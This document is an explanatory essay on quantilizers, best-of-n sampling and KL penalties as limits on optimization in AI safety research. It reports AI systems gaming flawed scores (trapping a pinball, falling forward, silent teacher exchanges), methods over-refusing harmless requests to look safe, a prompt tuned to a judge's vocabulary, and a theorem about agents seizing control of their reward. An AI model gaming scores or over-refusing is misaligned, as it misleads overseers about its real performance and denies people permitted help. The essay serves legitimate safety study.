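Google DeepMind considered quantilizers in its 2025 plan for making advanced AI safe, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), and decided against them. Shah, Irpan and colleagues describe the intuition that a system has to optimize harder to find a way to cheat on its objective than to find the behaviour its designers want. The first reviewer in the table above fits that intuition. But they expect a quantilizer to perform significantly worse because it restricts the agent's planning and execution uniformly,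 so they don't expect the method to be worth the lost performance.

Shah and colleagues give no measurements, and they note that most ways of limiting optimization have not been tested on frontier systems. They name one exception, a method that limits how far ahead an agent plans. It rewards each step according to whether an overseer approves of it, instead of rewarding the final outcome, so the agent gains nothing from a long scheme that the overseer can't follow.

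The objection to uniform restriction is strong for some research tasks. If a proof checker will reject any false proof, limiting how hard the system searches for a proof makes it less useful without any benefit. An organization could use a quantilizer only for decisions that nobody can check in time and a maximizer for the rest. This would give up less usefulness, but the organization would need to know which outputs are safe to check afterwards.

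*Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes a stronger version of the objection, arguing that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base distribution to the extent that it is more powerful. This holds in the worst case, but not when the score is unrelated to harm.

Another complaint in the post is the cost of computing. To find one proposal in the top thousandth, a system has to draw and score about a thousand. If each costs 50 cents, the total is $500, which is cheap for a research proposal. Scoring is much more expensive when it requires running an experiment. At 30 minutes of training per method, as in the study by Chen and colleagues, a thousand methods would keep one GPU busy for about three weeks.

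#### What one time in a thousand would be worth

Defenders of quantilization reply that many research tasks need only a result that a good human team would reach one time in a thousand. A 0.001-quantilizer with an accurate score would produce a result at that level on every run, which would be extremely valuable for most problems.

Shah and colleagues plan for a standard that is also close to this: systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A 0.01-quantilizer over skilled adults' work, again with an accurate score, would produce only work from the best 1%. The two standards aren't quite the same, because one percentile ranks people and the other ranks pieces of work. However, Shah and colleagues see no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level. Quantilizing gives up more usefulness as other systems move past that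 level, because the base distribution stays the same.

The defence also needs a base distribution that someone can sample from. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea. At that rate, a thousand human proposals for one question could cost $1.2 million.

#### Human ideas against automated ones

For their human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the faults. The researchers submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. Chen's team implemented each idea, ran the training three times from different random starting points, and scored the results the same way as the agents' methods.

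The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. This seems to count against a quantilizer based on human work, but Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not run and improve their ideas while the agents could try again after every score. They add that the agents' figure is inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, and that the human participants may not be the strongest researchers in the field.

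The results for deception suggest how much selection alone could recover. Anthropic, the Claude developer where much of the research took place, reports that six researchers' proposals closed 20% of the gap on average. The best automated method closed 82% in one run and 85% on average over several. Anthropic also says that the automated method did 20% better than the best human proposal. That could mean a fifth or 20 percentage points, so the best human proposal closed between 62% and 71% of the gap. Keeping the best of six human proposals makes no proposal more than six times as likely as before, and here it would have at least tripled the average result. Six proposals are too few to tell us how often this would happen.

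The best human idea for deception and the best automated method also used the same core technique, which was to train the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. The automated method added refinements, such as pairing examples that differ only in whether a planted statement is true. At least here, a human researcher had thought of the winning approach within eight hours.

On three of the seven faults, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero. This is partly because a method gets zero overall unless it improves on every one of its benchmarks. Still, if nearly all proposals in a base distribution are worthless, a quantilizer needs either a much smaller q or a better base distribution.

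A better base might be what researchers produce after a week of experiments. Some indirect evidence suggests that iteration matters more than the starting idea. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. When five agents on one team started from five different human ideas, their methods were more varied at first, but the difference disappeared after about 20 methods. Nobody has collected finished human projects on these faults, so it isn't known how close they would come to the agents' results.

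#### What maximizing cost in the same study

The agents were trying to get the highest possible score, so the study also shows harm that the score did not measure. The models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. Every winning method still passed the check on general abilities, because the drops were within its margin of error.

In a separate run on a larger model, Chen and colleagues scored ten faults at once and added a check for refusing harmless requests. The highest-scoring method reached 48, compared with about 22 for the best method that passed all the checks, but it refused harmless requests far more often, which can make a method look safe.

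This fault was too common for a quantilizer to protect much against it. In that run, 69 of the 340 methods the team scored, about one in five, refused too much. The extra check worked better because the designers had foreseen the problem and could measure it.

The study therefore gives only modest support to each side. On tasks with good benchmarks, the audit results suggest that a large q would reduce performance only slightly, so Shah and colleagues may overestimate the loss for this kind of work. But the guarantee also adds little on these tasks, since designers can measure the common faults directly and the rare ones do limited damage to a small experimental model.

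The guarantee would matter more for research whose mistakes are hard to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could produce results that look compelling but contain critical errors, leaving people falsely confident that a system is safe. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to this kind of research. The guarantee would still apply there, but reviewers who can't see the errors also judge quality poorly, so lowering q would raise true value only slightly. Designers would therefore have little reason to move far from imitation.

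## Best-of-n sampling, KL penalties and what experiments show

Developers of language models already use a method much like a quantilizer, called best-of-n sampling. A system draws n answers from a base distribution γ, usually a language model, then scores each one and returns the highest scorer. The scores usually come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Researchers have studied best-of-n far more than quantilization, so most of the evidence on limited selection comes from it.

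### The cost guarantee of best-of-n

Best-of-n can return an action only if it turns up among the n draws. Each draw produces action a with probability γ(a), so the chance that at least one of them does is at most n × γ(a). The density ratio is therefore at most n for every action, whatever the score. From there Taylor's proof runs as before, with n in place of 1/q:

E_best-of-n[c] ≤ n × E_γ[c].

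The argument applies to every method that returns one of n samples, because it doesn't depend on how the system chooses among them. In the running example with 10,000 proposals, if the reviewer ranks the flawed one first, best-of-100 returns it with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 0.995%. The expected cost is 9.95, compared with 10 for a 0.01-quantilizer.

If no two answers have the same score, best-of-n's density ratio for an answer a is n × F(a)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(a) is the share of γ that scores no higher than a. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) use this formula in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* to calculate how far best-of-n moves from its base. At n = 100, the ratio is 100 for the best answer, 37 for one at the 99th percentile and almost zero for a median answer. A 0.01-quantilizer's ratio jumps from 0 to 100 at the cut-off.

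Win rate and KL divergence also help to compare the methods. The win rate is the chance that a method's answer outscores one random draw from γ. For best-of-n it is n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 answers, including the extra draw, is equally likely to score highest. For a quantilizer it is 1 − q/2, because its answers lie on average halfway into the top fraction q. The KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n. For a quantilizer it is ln(1/q), because every answer it keeps has a density ratio of exactly 1/q.

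| | Best-of-100 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Quantilizer, q = 0.0198 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 100 | 100 | 50.5 |
| Win rate | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Average score if scores are normal (standard deviations above the mean) | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

With the same limit on the density ratio, the quantilizer scores higher, as Taylor's optimality result implies. Best-of-100 scores lower because 37% of the time none of its draws comes from the top 1%. A quantilizer can match best-of-100's win rate with a density ratio of about 50, which halves the bound on expected harm. Best-of-n looks better only on KL divergence. Gui and colleagues show that its win rate is within one percentage point of the highest possible for its KL divergence.

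Best-of-n has a small advantage when faults are common. If one human proposal in 100 has a fault that makes the reviewer rank it above all the sound ones, a 0.01-quantilizer picks a faulty proposal every time, while best-of-100 does so about 63% of the time.

Best-of-n is also easier to run than an exact quantilizer, because nobody can score every possible proposal. One can approximate a quantilizer by drawing N answers and returning a random one from the best N × q. An action a appears N × γ(a) times on average, and the system returns each draw with probability at most 1/(N × q), so the density ratio still can't exceed 1/q. With q = 0.01 and N = 100, this procedure is best-of-100. Raising N to 1,000 gives a win rate of about 99.45%, less than half a percentage point higher.

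Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose this procedure without mentioning Taylor's work. They start from a system that maximizes its score minus a heavy penalty on any part of the density ratio above a limit M, and prove that the best policy is to sample from the top 1/M of the base, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. Carey mentions an earlier rediscovery of the same rule in a 2017 paper on planning with a learned model.

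### What a KL penalty limits

Best-of-n leaves the base model unchanged. The more common approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model itself to earn a higher score. Training also subtracts a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the original model. Without the penalty, the ideal result of training would be a model that always gives its single top-scoring answer, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out. This would happen even if the score were perfect. With the penalty, the best policy is

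P(a) = γ(a) × exp(U(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A large β keeps the policy near γ, and a small one brings it close to a maximizer. Here is the policy with β = 2 for the familiar four proposals, next to the 0.2-quantilizer:

| Proposal | Proxy score | Base probability | KL-penalized probability | Its density ratio | Quantilizer's probability | Its density ratio |
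|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 6.6 | 0.25 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 0.50 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The KL-penalized policy has a smaller divergence (0.6 nats against 1.2), but its maximum density ratio is higher and its average score is lower (6.4 against 7.0). Its divergence comes from raising the probability of A, the rarest proposal.

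Choosing β does not by itself set a limit on the density ratio. If the scores lie between a minimum and a maximum, the ratio can't exceed exp((maximum − minimum)/β), but this limit can be very large. It is about 485 million when the scores span 10 points and β = 0.5. If the scores have no maximum, the ratio has no limit.

Setting a ceiling on the divergence doesn't solve this, because making a rare action much more likely can add little to the divergence, as the shifted policy in the running example showed. With a ceiling of 0.1 nats, a policy can still raise an event's probability from one in a billion to about 0.7%, an increase of nearly seven million times. A quantilizer with a divergence of 0.1 nats has q = 0.905, so it makes no event more than about 1.1 times as likely.

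A KL limit does give some guarantee if the score's error has a known range. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a policy's average error can then differ from the base policy's by at most the range times the square root of half the divergence. For best-of-100 in the running example, the range is 1,000 and the divergence is 3.6, which gives a bound of about 1,340. This bound is useless because no policy's average error could exceed 1,000. The density ratio of the same policy gives a bound of 10.

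Gui and colleagues point out that the divergence is also hard to estimate from a finite sample of very high-dimensional text. Training against the estimate may exploit its errors. In their experiments, models with similar measured divergence wrote answers of very different lengths. A policy that returns one of n draws has a known limit on its divergence, which doesn't have to be estimated.

### Heavy-tailed errors

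*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail when the score's error is heavy-tailed, meaning here that the chance of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from γ.

The construction takes a threshold t and raises the probability that the error exceeds t to 10/t, keeping relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged. Suppose that under γ the error follows the Pareto distribution from the previous section, scaled to have a minimum of 1 and an average of 2.

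| Threshold t | Chance under γ | Chance under the policy | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) | Density ratio above t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 20 | 0.08 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 20 | 0.00015 | 10 million |

As the threshold rises, the policy can exceed it less often and still gain the same 20 points. The divergence also depends on the logarithm of how rare the errors are, but for a heavy-tailed error this logarithm grows too slowly to offset this drop in frequency. With a normally distributed error, a divergence of 0.00015 nats could raise the average score by at most 0.017 standard deviations.

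None of the 20 points come from true value. If true value is light-tailed, its average must return to the base level as the divergence shrinks to zero, however high the score is. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome, a very high score with no gain in value, catastrophic Goodhart. They don't claim that training will necessarily lead to it, because many policies earn a high penalized score, and which of them training finds depends on its dynamics.

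A quantilizer can't adopt the policies in this table unless q is tiny, because they need density ratios of 10,000 or more. Its cost guarantee also requires only that the average hidden cost be finite, so quantilization avoids the safety part of the problem.

Quantilization can still stop being useful when the error is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also study a satisficer that draws from γ and accepts only answers that score at least t, which is equivalent to a quantilizer. They assume that the error is independent of true value and has a much heavier tail. As t rises, the average true value of the accepted answers falls back to the average under γ, because a very high score is then almost always due to an enormous error, which carries no information about quality.

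Suppose, for example, that the true values of proposals are normally distributed, and that one proposal in 100, regardless of quality, gets a bonus large enough to rank it above all the others.

| q | Share of picks with the undeserved bonus | Average true value (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 1.7 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 1.3 |
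| 0.01 | 100% | 0 |

At q = 0.01 the quantilizer does no better than a random draw and uses 100 times as much computing. The wasted computing is not a disaster as long as the bonus doesn't favour harmful proposals.

Light-tailed errors are not enough to prevent this. In another example from *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the reviewer scores very good and very bad work exactly right but is erratic about middling work. Its errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of quality, so it looks unbiased. The highest scores still go to middling work that got lucky, and as selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected work falls back to that of the base. Some reviewers plausibly behave this way.

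Kwa and colleagues then tested two real, open reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and used Starling to score 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model as well. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that the distribution of Starling's scores on random strings was ambiguous. A search for strings that Starling overrated also found nothing dangerous. The best such string was so improbable under the Llama model that a policy using it 1% of the time would diverge from that model by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

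So heavy-tailed error probably doesn't affect reward models like these, at least within the range that search covered. It is even less of a concern when a reviewer scores research out of ten, since a bounded score can't have a heavy tail. It matters more for a system that pursues citations or revenue. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. Capping its reward would remove the problem, but the agent would then have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

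### Carey's simulated tasks

In 2019, Carey published the first experiments with quantilizers trained on human demonstrations. The experiments used small neural networks and are now mainly of historical interest. In each of the three tasks, the agent receives a flawed score instead of the true measure of performance.

- In Mountain Car, a car starts between two hills and should reach a finish line quickly. The score rewards being far to the right.
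- In Hopper, a simulated robot should hop forward without falling. The score is its average forward lean.
- In Video Pinball, an Atari game, the score is the ordinary game score. The true measure subtracts a penalty for keeping the ball trapped between two bumpers, a trick that earns points indefinitely.

People supplied the base distributions by playing Mountain Car 901 times, Hopper 3,835 times and Video Pinball 380 times. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the attempts by the flawed score, kept the top fraction q and trained a network to imitate those. Carey also trained an imitator on all the attempts and a reinforcement-learning agent to maximize the flawed score.

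All three maximizers gamed their scores. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on the true measure in every task.

Against the imitator the results were mostly disappointing. Only one quantilizer clearly beat it, the one with q = 0.01 in Hopper. Larger values of q made little difference there, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract, which says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, is therefore too generous. (The paper is also inconsistent about which values of q it tested. The methods section gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5, but the results include 0.1 and 0.01.)

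One likely reason is a shortage of data. At q = 0.01, a quantilizer learns from about 38 attempts in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. Carey lists two sources of error that the theory ignores. The quantilizer has only samples of the base distribution, and the network only approximates the top fraction.

The theory explains little of the quantilizer's success in Hopper. Video Pinball is the only task where the quantilizer has a guarantee, because the hidden part of the reward is never positive. It has no guarantee in Hopper, but human attempts that leaned further forward also tended to perform well, so keeping the attempts with the most lean also kept good ones. These tests suggest that an imitator is hard to beat when the score is a poor measure of quality within the base distribution.

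### Selection from language models

Each extra answer from a language model takes little compute, so researchers can draw thousands per question and see what happens as n grows. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues did this in two settings in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025).

In the first experiment, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 60,000 answers to a single prompt, and a reward model scored them. The team defined the true reward as equal to this score, except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. Under best-of-n, true reward rose with n and then fell. The team also tested a softened version, which picks one of the n answers at random with an adjustable preference for high scores. Its density ratio is also at most n. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, the softened version had about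 10% more expected true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards.

The second setting is more realistic. The team used a dataset with 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and treated the scores of a reward model trained on human preferences as the true reward. They trained much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters, on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by the larger one. In half of the conditions, they made a quarter of the labels wrong. In some runs, true reward again peaked and then declined as n grew. Adjusting n, or the strength of the preference, kept performance at its peak. Where a small model's scores always disagreed with the true reward, the best setting was no selection.

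Khalaf and colleagues call such adjustment hedging, and their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best setting from a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true scores. It relies on a theorem that, as n grows, expected true reward either moves in one direction or has a single turning point. The theorem as printed covers every bounded true reward, but it fails for some of them. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. Expected true reward under best-of-n then rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at about n = 45 and is back above 0.6 at n = 1,000. A reviewer who overrates polished work but recognizes exceptional work would produce this kind of curve, and a search for one peak could settle on n = 3.

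HedgeTune also needs true scores, which for research means expert grades. A rare flaw would usually be absent from the sample of graded proposals, so HedgeTune would choose n as if the flaw didn't exist. The density ratio would still limit the expected harm, but only to n times the base model's expected harm.

#### Whether best-of-n is the best method

Theorists disagree about whether best-of-n is a good way to use an imperfect score, mostly because they measure success differently. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them? (2025)* measures success by expected true reward and assumes that the reward model's average squared error is small on answers from the base model. It constructs cases in which best-of-n's shortfall grows with the square root of n, so a more complicated method does better.

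Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, which is how often people would prefer the chosen answer to a random one from the base. They let ε be the chance that the reward model misorders two random answers from the base. Because the density ratio of best-of-n is at most n, misordering can lower its true win rate by at most n × ε. They prove that no method that only draws answers and reads their scores can guarantee a much better win rate than best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

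The same reasoning gives a formula for quantilizers. The true win rate is at least

1 − q/2 − ε/q,

which is highest at q = √(2ε), where it equals 1 − √(2ε). If the reward model misorders one pair in 1,000, the best q is about 0.045 and the guaranteed win rate is 95.5%. If it misorders one pair in eight, the guarantee is 50%, the same as for a random draw from the base. Reviewers of research are unlikely to be more accurate than that. Korbak and colleagues mention two well-known studies in which pairs of human annotators agreed on only 68% and 72% of comparisons between language-model answers. A reviewer this inaccurate may still help in practice, since the formula assumes that its errors fall where they do most damage.

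Sriraman and Block prove that, once M is fixed, extra draws no longer make the result of their quantilizer-like variant worse. This is narrower than their claim that the variant "provably eliminates reward-hacking", because designers still have to choose M, and if M is too large the system can exploit the score as badly as best-of-n does. They tested neither method in experiments, and they expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice.

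Win rate is also the wrong measure for rare harm, because it depends on how often an answer is better, not on how much worse it is when it's worse. In the running example, picking the flawed safety test one time in 100 lowers the win rate by at most one percentage point but makes the expected hidden cost 100 times as high as under γ. An organization worried about such a test needs to know the expected cost or the probability of the disaster, and both depend on the largest density ratio.

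#### Weights, selection and prompts

Wahi compares three ways of raising a score, which are training a model's weights, selecting among its answers and rewriting its instructions. The paper has no new experiments with language models. Its main illustration is an exact calculation with five possible outputs and two imperfect reviewers:

| Output | Base probability | True value | Reviewer A's score | Reviewer B's score |
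|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Reviewer A overrates two rare outputs, and reviewer B overrates the most common one. Under reviewer A, best-of-n reaches an average true value of 0.68 at n = 8 and then sinks towards 0.1 as it settles on output e. A KL-penalized policy reaches 0.67 before it declines. Wahi leaves out quantilizers, but they are easy to compute from the same numbers:

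| Limit on the density ratio (n or 1/q) | Reviewer A, best-of-n | Reviewer A, quantilizer | Reviewer B, best-of-n | Reviewer B, quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0 |

With reviewer A, the quantilizer reaches a higher peak than best-of-n because q = 0.2 keeps all of the excellent output c and dilutes the two overrated ones. It also loses more if q is too small, because its density ratio reaches the maximum allowed. With reviewer B, any amount of selection does harm, and limiting the density ratio doesn't prevent this because the output that the reviewer overrates makes up half of the base.

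Wahi also gives a small counterexample to the idea that a policy further from the base is more open to exploitation. The worst policy in one group diverges from the base by only 0.013 nats but leans towards the output that the reviewer overrates. A policy in another group diverges by 0.28 nats but does less damage because it leans away from that output.

The only evidence from a working system concerns prompts. Changing a production prompt raised the rate at which a model judge approved the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at finding defects didn't change. The system had picked up the judge's preferred vocabulary. This is a single case without a controlled comparison.

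Of the three methods, only selection automatically limits the density ratio, which makes it useful for a quantilizer. Adding one line to a prompt, for example, can make a formerly rare phrase appear in every answer. Suppose a team runs best-of-10 over a model's proposals and also rewrites the model's instructions whenever the reviewer's scores are low. The limit of 10 then applies relative to whatever the rewritten instructions produce, which may be very different from the proposals that experts checked.

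### Research outputs

None of these studies selected among research proposals or papers, so they do not test what matters most about the guarantee for research. The simulated tasks have an exact measure of performance, and Khalaf and colleagues treated a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. Research has no such measure, and expert graders may miss the same flaws that the reviewer misses.

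The studies also measured average quality, which depends mostly on common errors. The dataset in Khalaf and colleagues' second setting has enough answers per prompt that a flaw found in one in 10,000 answers would appear about once. But the scores from a reward model trained on people's preferences would hardly reflect a flaw that causes harm only after someone acts on the answer. So the experiments have tested whether selecting answers by an imperfect score eventually backfires, which it often does, but not whether it makes rare and serious harm more likely.

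An organization could test this by planting flawed proposals. Suppose it adds ten to a pool of 10,000 human proposals and asks its reviewer for the top 100. If the reviewer is indifferent to the flaw, the top 100 will contain 0.1 of them on average. If the reviewer strongly favors the flaw, all ten will be there, and a 0.01-quantilizer will pick a flawed proposal 10% of the time. The result would show how close a real reviewer comes to the worst case that the theorem assumes, but only for flaws that someone had thought of planting.

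## When the base distribution is learned from data

To save people work, a quantilizer has to draw from an imitator, a model trained to predict what trusted people would write. The imitator's distribution γ̂ only approximates the human distribution γ.

### What the guarantee covers when γ is a model

Taylor's three-step proof works for any base distribution, so it works for γ̂:

E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ̂[c]/q.

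Quantilization limits expected harm only relative to the learned model. If the model proposes harmful work ten times as often as the people it imitates, the limit is ten times as high as it would be with those people as the base distribution.

A limit relative to people has to include the imitator's error. Let δ be the total variation distance between γ and γ̂, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. Suppose also that no action costs more than C. The difference in expected cost is

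E_γ̂[c] − E_γ[c] = Σ (γ̂(a) − γ(a)) × c(a).

Only actions with too much probability under the model add to this sum. Their surplus probability comes to δ in total, and each costs at most C, so the sum is at most δC. Therefore

E_Q[c] ≤ (E_γ[c] + δC)/q.

Dividing by q amplifies the imitation error as much as it amplifies the human cost.

In the running example, suppose the model gives the flawed proposal a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.0001 and spreads the rest evenly. Then δ is 0.0009, C is 1,000 and the expected cost of sampling from the model is 1 instead of 0.1. If the reviewer ranks the flawed proposal first, a 0.01-quantilizer picks it 10% of the time, so the expected cost is 100 instead of 10. This equals the bound, (0.1 + 0.9)/0.01.

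By the usual measure, this is an excellent imitator. The KL divergence of the human distribution from the model's is

0.0001 × ln(0.0001/0.001) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999/0.999) ≈ −0.00023 + 0.00090 = 0.00067 nats.

For real texts, δ is usually too large for the bound to be useful, because it counts every difference in wording. If half of all human proposals contain a semicolon and the model's never do, δ is at least 0.5, even though semicolons don't affect the hidden cost. The derivation still works if designers first group proposals that have the same hidden cost and then measure δ over the groups instead of the individual texts. In the running example there are two groups, flawed and harmless. With real proposals, designers can't group them reliably because the cost is hidden.

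### Missing and surplus probability

Training a predictive model minimizes the average of −ln γ̂(a) over things people wrote. With enough data, this is the same as minimizing the KL divergence of γ from γ̂. The penalty is large each time people do something to which the model gives almost no probability. If the model gives probability to something people never do, the only penalty is that slightly less probability is left for everything else.

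| Probability among people | Probability under the model | Added training loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.036 |
| 1% | 1 in a billion | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0 | infinite |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.0095 |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.010 |
| 0 | 1% | 0.010 |

If the model overestimates an action's probability by about one percentage point, its training loss rises by about 0.01 nats, whether people take that action once in 10,000 tries or never. But a 0.01-quantilizer can take an action with a model probability of 1% every time, however rare it is among people. Underestimating the probability of a harmful action makes the quantilizer safer, but training penalizes that error far more than overestimating, which makes the quantilizer more dangerous.

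A low training loss does not bound δ tightly either. By Pinsker's inequality, δ is at most the square root of half the divergence, which is 0.018 for the imitator above. With that δ, the bound on expected cost would be about 1,840, more than the cost of picking the flawed proposal every time.

### Checking the model's own output

Designers can measure E_γ̂[c] directly, without comparing the model with people, by drawing as many proposals from the model as they like and paying experts to look for serious faults. If the model makes the flawed proposal one time in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of containing it.

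Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, turn this kind of check into a procedure for setting a limit on the density ratio. They start from a reference policy that is already safe, which can be a learned model, and record which of its actions break a constraint. To estimate the risk of a new policy, they multiply each recorded loss by the ratio of the new policy's probability for that action to the reference policy's, and add an allowance for the next, unseen action. They try limits from strictest to loosest and take the loosest one for which it and every stricter limit tried meet the user's risk tolerance. Checking each limit in order matters because choosing the loosest limit that looks safe on its own would favour policies whose risk the sample happens to understate.

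This addresses a problem with choosing q, because designers can state how much risk they accept and let the data determine the density ratio. The guarantee holds for finite samples if losses have an upper limit. In experiments on designing biological sequences, a moderate limit on risk even improved the results, because the system wasted fewer evaluations on sequences that violated the constraints.

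Those constraints are observable, though. If experts overlook a flaw in a safety test, they will record the test as harmless and the procedure will set the limit too loosely. The sample also has to come from the same kind of questions the system will face later, which is hard to arrange for research.

### Imitators in situations nobody has seen

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study what happens when an agent stays close to an imitator and then faces a new situation. They note that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so even if the agent and the people being imitated are both close to the imitator, the agent can be infinitely far from those people.

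For example, suppose people never take some action, an imitator gives it a probability of 0.001, and an agent copies the imitator exactly. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the people's divergence from the imitator is about 0.001 nats. But the agent's divergence from the people is infinite, because the agent sometimes takes that action.

Bounds on the largest density ratio multiply. If the imitator makes no action more than r times as likely as people do, a quantilizer that uses the imitator as its base distribution makes no action more than r/q times as likely as people do. In the running example, r is 10 and 1/q is 100, so the flawed proposal becomes 1,000 times as likely as it is among people. But training puts no limit on r, which is infinite if the imitator gives any probability to an action people never take.

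#### The theorem

The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator called Solomonoff induction. It considers every computer program that predicts the next action from the history so far, and gives each a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs start with more weight. As trusted people act, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and it predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions. Nobody can compute this exactly, but it is a standard model of careful, open-minded prediction.

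The agent maximizes a score U subject to a limit on its total KL divergence from this imitator. Cohen and colleagues consider cases where achieving a near-maximal score is dangerous. For instance, the surest way to earn the maximum reward forever might be to take control of whatever issues the reward.

Now let E be a kind of event that has never happened before. The theorem says that once E happens, there is a policy with a near-maximal expected score whose divergence from the imitator is at most

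Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(s) + d bits.

K(x) is the length of the shortest program that computes x, and s is a number that a search program uses to recognize a good enough policy. The constant d accounts for the search program's code. The proof has five steps.

1. Take any program that predicts people's behaviour. Build a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens, then searches for a near-optimal policy and predicts that people will follow it.
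2. The variant is at most Δ bits longer than the original, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times as large.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions. No amount of data can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.
4. This is true of every program, so when E happens, at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the total weight belongs to variants that predict near-optimal behaviour.
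5. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it, which limits the divergence to Δ bits.

(The printed theorem divides by log 2 where the proof multiplies by it, which makes the printed limit about twice as large as necessary when measured in nats.)

The argument holds no matter how safely the people behaved. More data helps only by making new events more complicated to describe, and it does so very slowly. For example, the event "a billion steps have passed" takes few bits to describe but doesn't happen until step one billion. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent can use none of its allowed divergence while it imitates people, then use all of it at once when such an event occurs.

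### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model that was close to the state of the art as a pure predictor. In a 256-token conversation, the agent wrote a teacher's lines and Mixtral's base model wrote the student's. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. The same base model served as the imitator, and they limited the agent's total divergence from it to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

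The agents with a 20-nat budget learned to say nothing. An empty line from the teacher tends to produce an empty reply from the student, which the classifier rates as neutral, worth 0.5. More of these short exchanges fit in a conversation, so the rewards add up. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty lines, after which the base model was likely to produce more. These agents also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more exchanges. The 10-nat budget was too small for the change in spacing. Those agents used almost all of it to move the conversation towards empty lines, with only moderate success.

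GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
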